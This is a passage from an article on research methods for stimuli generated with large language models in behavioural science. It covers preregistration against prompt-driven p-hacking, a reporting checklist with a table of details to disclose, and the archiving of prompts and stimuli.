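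Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, helps only if they have not already tried out the stimulus sets. Because anyone can run a released model repeatedly before registering a plan, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. The same approach would work for stimuli if researchers registered the briefs, prompts and selection rules, then generated the final set with the next model to appear. A less demanding version is to register the rules, generate more stimuli than the study needs, and choose at random among those that pass. A researcher who already has ten good sets should use stimuli from all of them.

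### What to report

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, asked a panel of 80 experts to vote on what studies should report. The 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the vote include the exact model and prompts, human checks and any processing of the output. Comparison with other models and assessment of the model's biases fell short and became optional, although both are central to judging generated stimuli. The full text, *GUIDE-LLM*, asks how researchers chose among multiple outputs, but has no item on how similar the chosen outputs are. For generated stimuli, a fuller list would be:

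| Subject | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, dates of use, and whether through a chat window or a programming interface |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model could remember earlier sessions |
| Prompts | Full text, including system instructions, examples and seeds, and how the final wording came about |
| Selection | Numbers generated and discarded, the rules, and who applied them |
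| Human edits | Each edited stimulus before and after editing |
| Similarity | Embedding measures, effective numbers and the share of the most common label, with the same figures for a human reference set |
| Stimuli | Everything participants saw, including any texts written during the study |

The dates matter because developers sometimes update a model without notice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this danger for studies that collect data in several waves. If a researcher generates the neutral emails in March and the warm ones in May, an update in April could cause a difference between them. Generating both versions in the same session avoids this. Some models no longer let users set the temperature, and a paper that uses one should say so.

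*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) considers it unrealistic to list every prompt a researcher tried, but recommends reporting what changed and how this affected the output. It acknowledges that such reporting does not prevent prompt-hacking. It would also be useful to report whether the researcher had seen any participants' responses before changing the prompt.

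*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) treats the prompts as part of a study's method and recommends archiving them with the stimuli. The stimuli are needed as well as the prompts because, as Alzahrani notes, the same prompt may produce different output the next time. The data file should also link every response to its stimulus, brief and generator, so that other researchers can reanalyse the results with stimuli as a random factor and check whether a few items account for the effect.
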